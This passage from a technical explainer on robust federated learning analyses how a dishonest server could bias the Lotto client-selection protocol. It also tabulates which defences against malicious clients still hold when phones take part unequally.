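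Lotto makes the draw fair only within the pool of eligible clients. If malicious phones are in that pool 20 times as often as honest ones, they are also drawn 20 times as often. A dishonest server can also exploit daily changes in the pool's size. Clients refuse to take part if the announced population is below a minimum, which has to be low enough for quiet hours. If the pool is four times larger at night, the server can announce the daytime size, attract four times as many volunteers and reject honest ones. The malicious share could then rise by a factor of about 5 instead of 1.3.

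The server may also be able to exploit its choice of round number. In the published protocol, clients check that the number is new, but not that it follows the previous one. A server that knows its colluding clients' keys could try millions of numbers in advance and announce one that selects unusually many of those clients. Requiring consecutive numbers would prevent this.

Lotto also needs a trusted registry that issues keys and makes it difficult to register many identities. Jiang and colleagues mention a Hong Kong certificate that requires a personal identity document. Such a check would keep out most fake clients, but it is hard to reconcile with anonymous participation.

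### Which defences still work

Unequal participation affects the defences described earlier in different ways:

| Defence | What still holds | What fails or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling enough clients, Allouah and colleagues | the sample-size formula, with the highest q′ of any round | a sample size calculated from q can be far too small |
| Any selection allowed, Data and Diggavi | the full guarantee, if the population has fewer than n/3 malicious clients | nothing further, but few large networks meet this condition |
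| Clipping gradient differences, Malinovsky and colleagues | the limit on harm from one small round, and the safety of large rounds, which can tolerate every malicious client at once | the convergence proof, which assumes uniform sampling |
| Storing updates, Otsuka and colleagues | a malicious share of q in the rule's input, since each client has one stored vector | the convergence proof, which assumes the same p for every client |
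| Lowest trusted loss, Kritharakis and colleagues | the bound of 2δ, if at least one participant is honest | the bound refers only to the honest clients that take part |
| Voting among models trained on fixed groups | the certificate, which counts malicious clients and not their turns | the models may be less accurate |
| Fixed norm limit | the limit on each malicious update | the total push grows with q′ |

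In DeMoA, the rate at which stored vectors shrink depends on the assumed participation probability p. If client i takes part with probability pᵢ instead, its vector settles around pᵢ/p times its gradient, so a phone that takes part half as often as assumed counts half as much. The earlier version, which left absent clients' vectors unchanged, does not have this problem.

The trusted-loss method tolerates unequal participation best, because it needs only one honest client per round, no matter how the server chose its clients. But it still can't learn from people whose phones never take part. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network, and that their system excluded phones with less than two gigabytes of memory.
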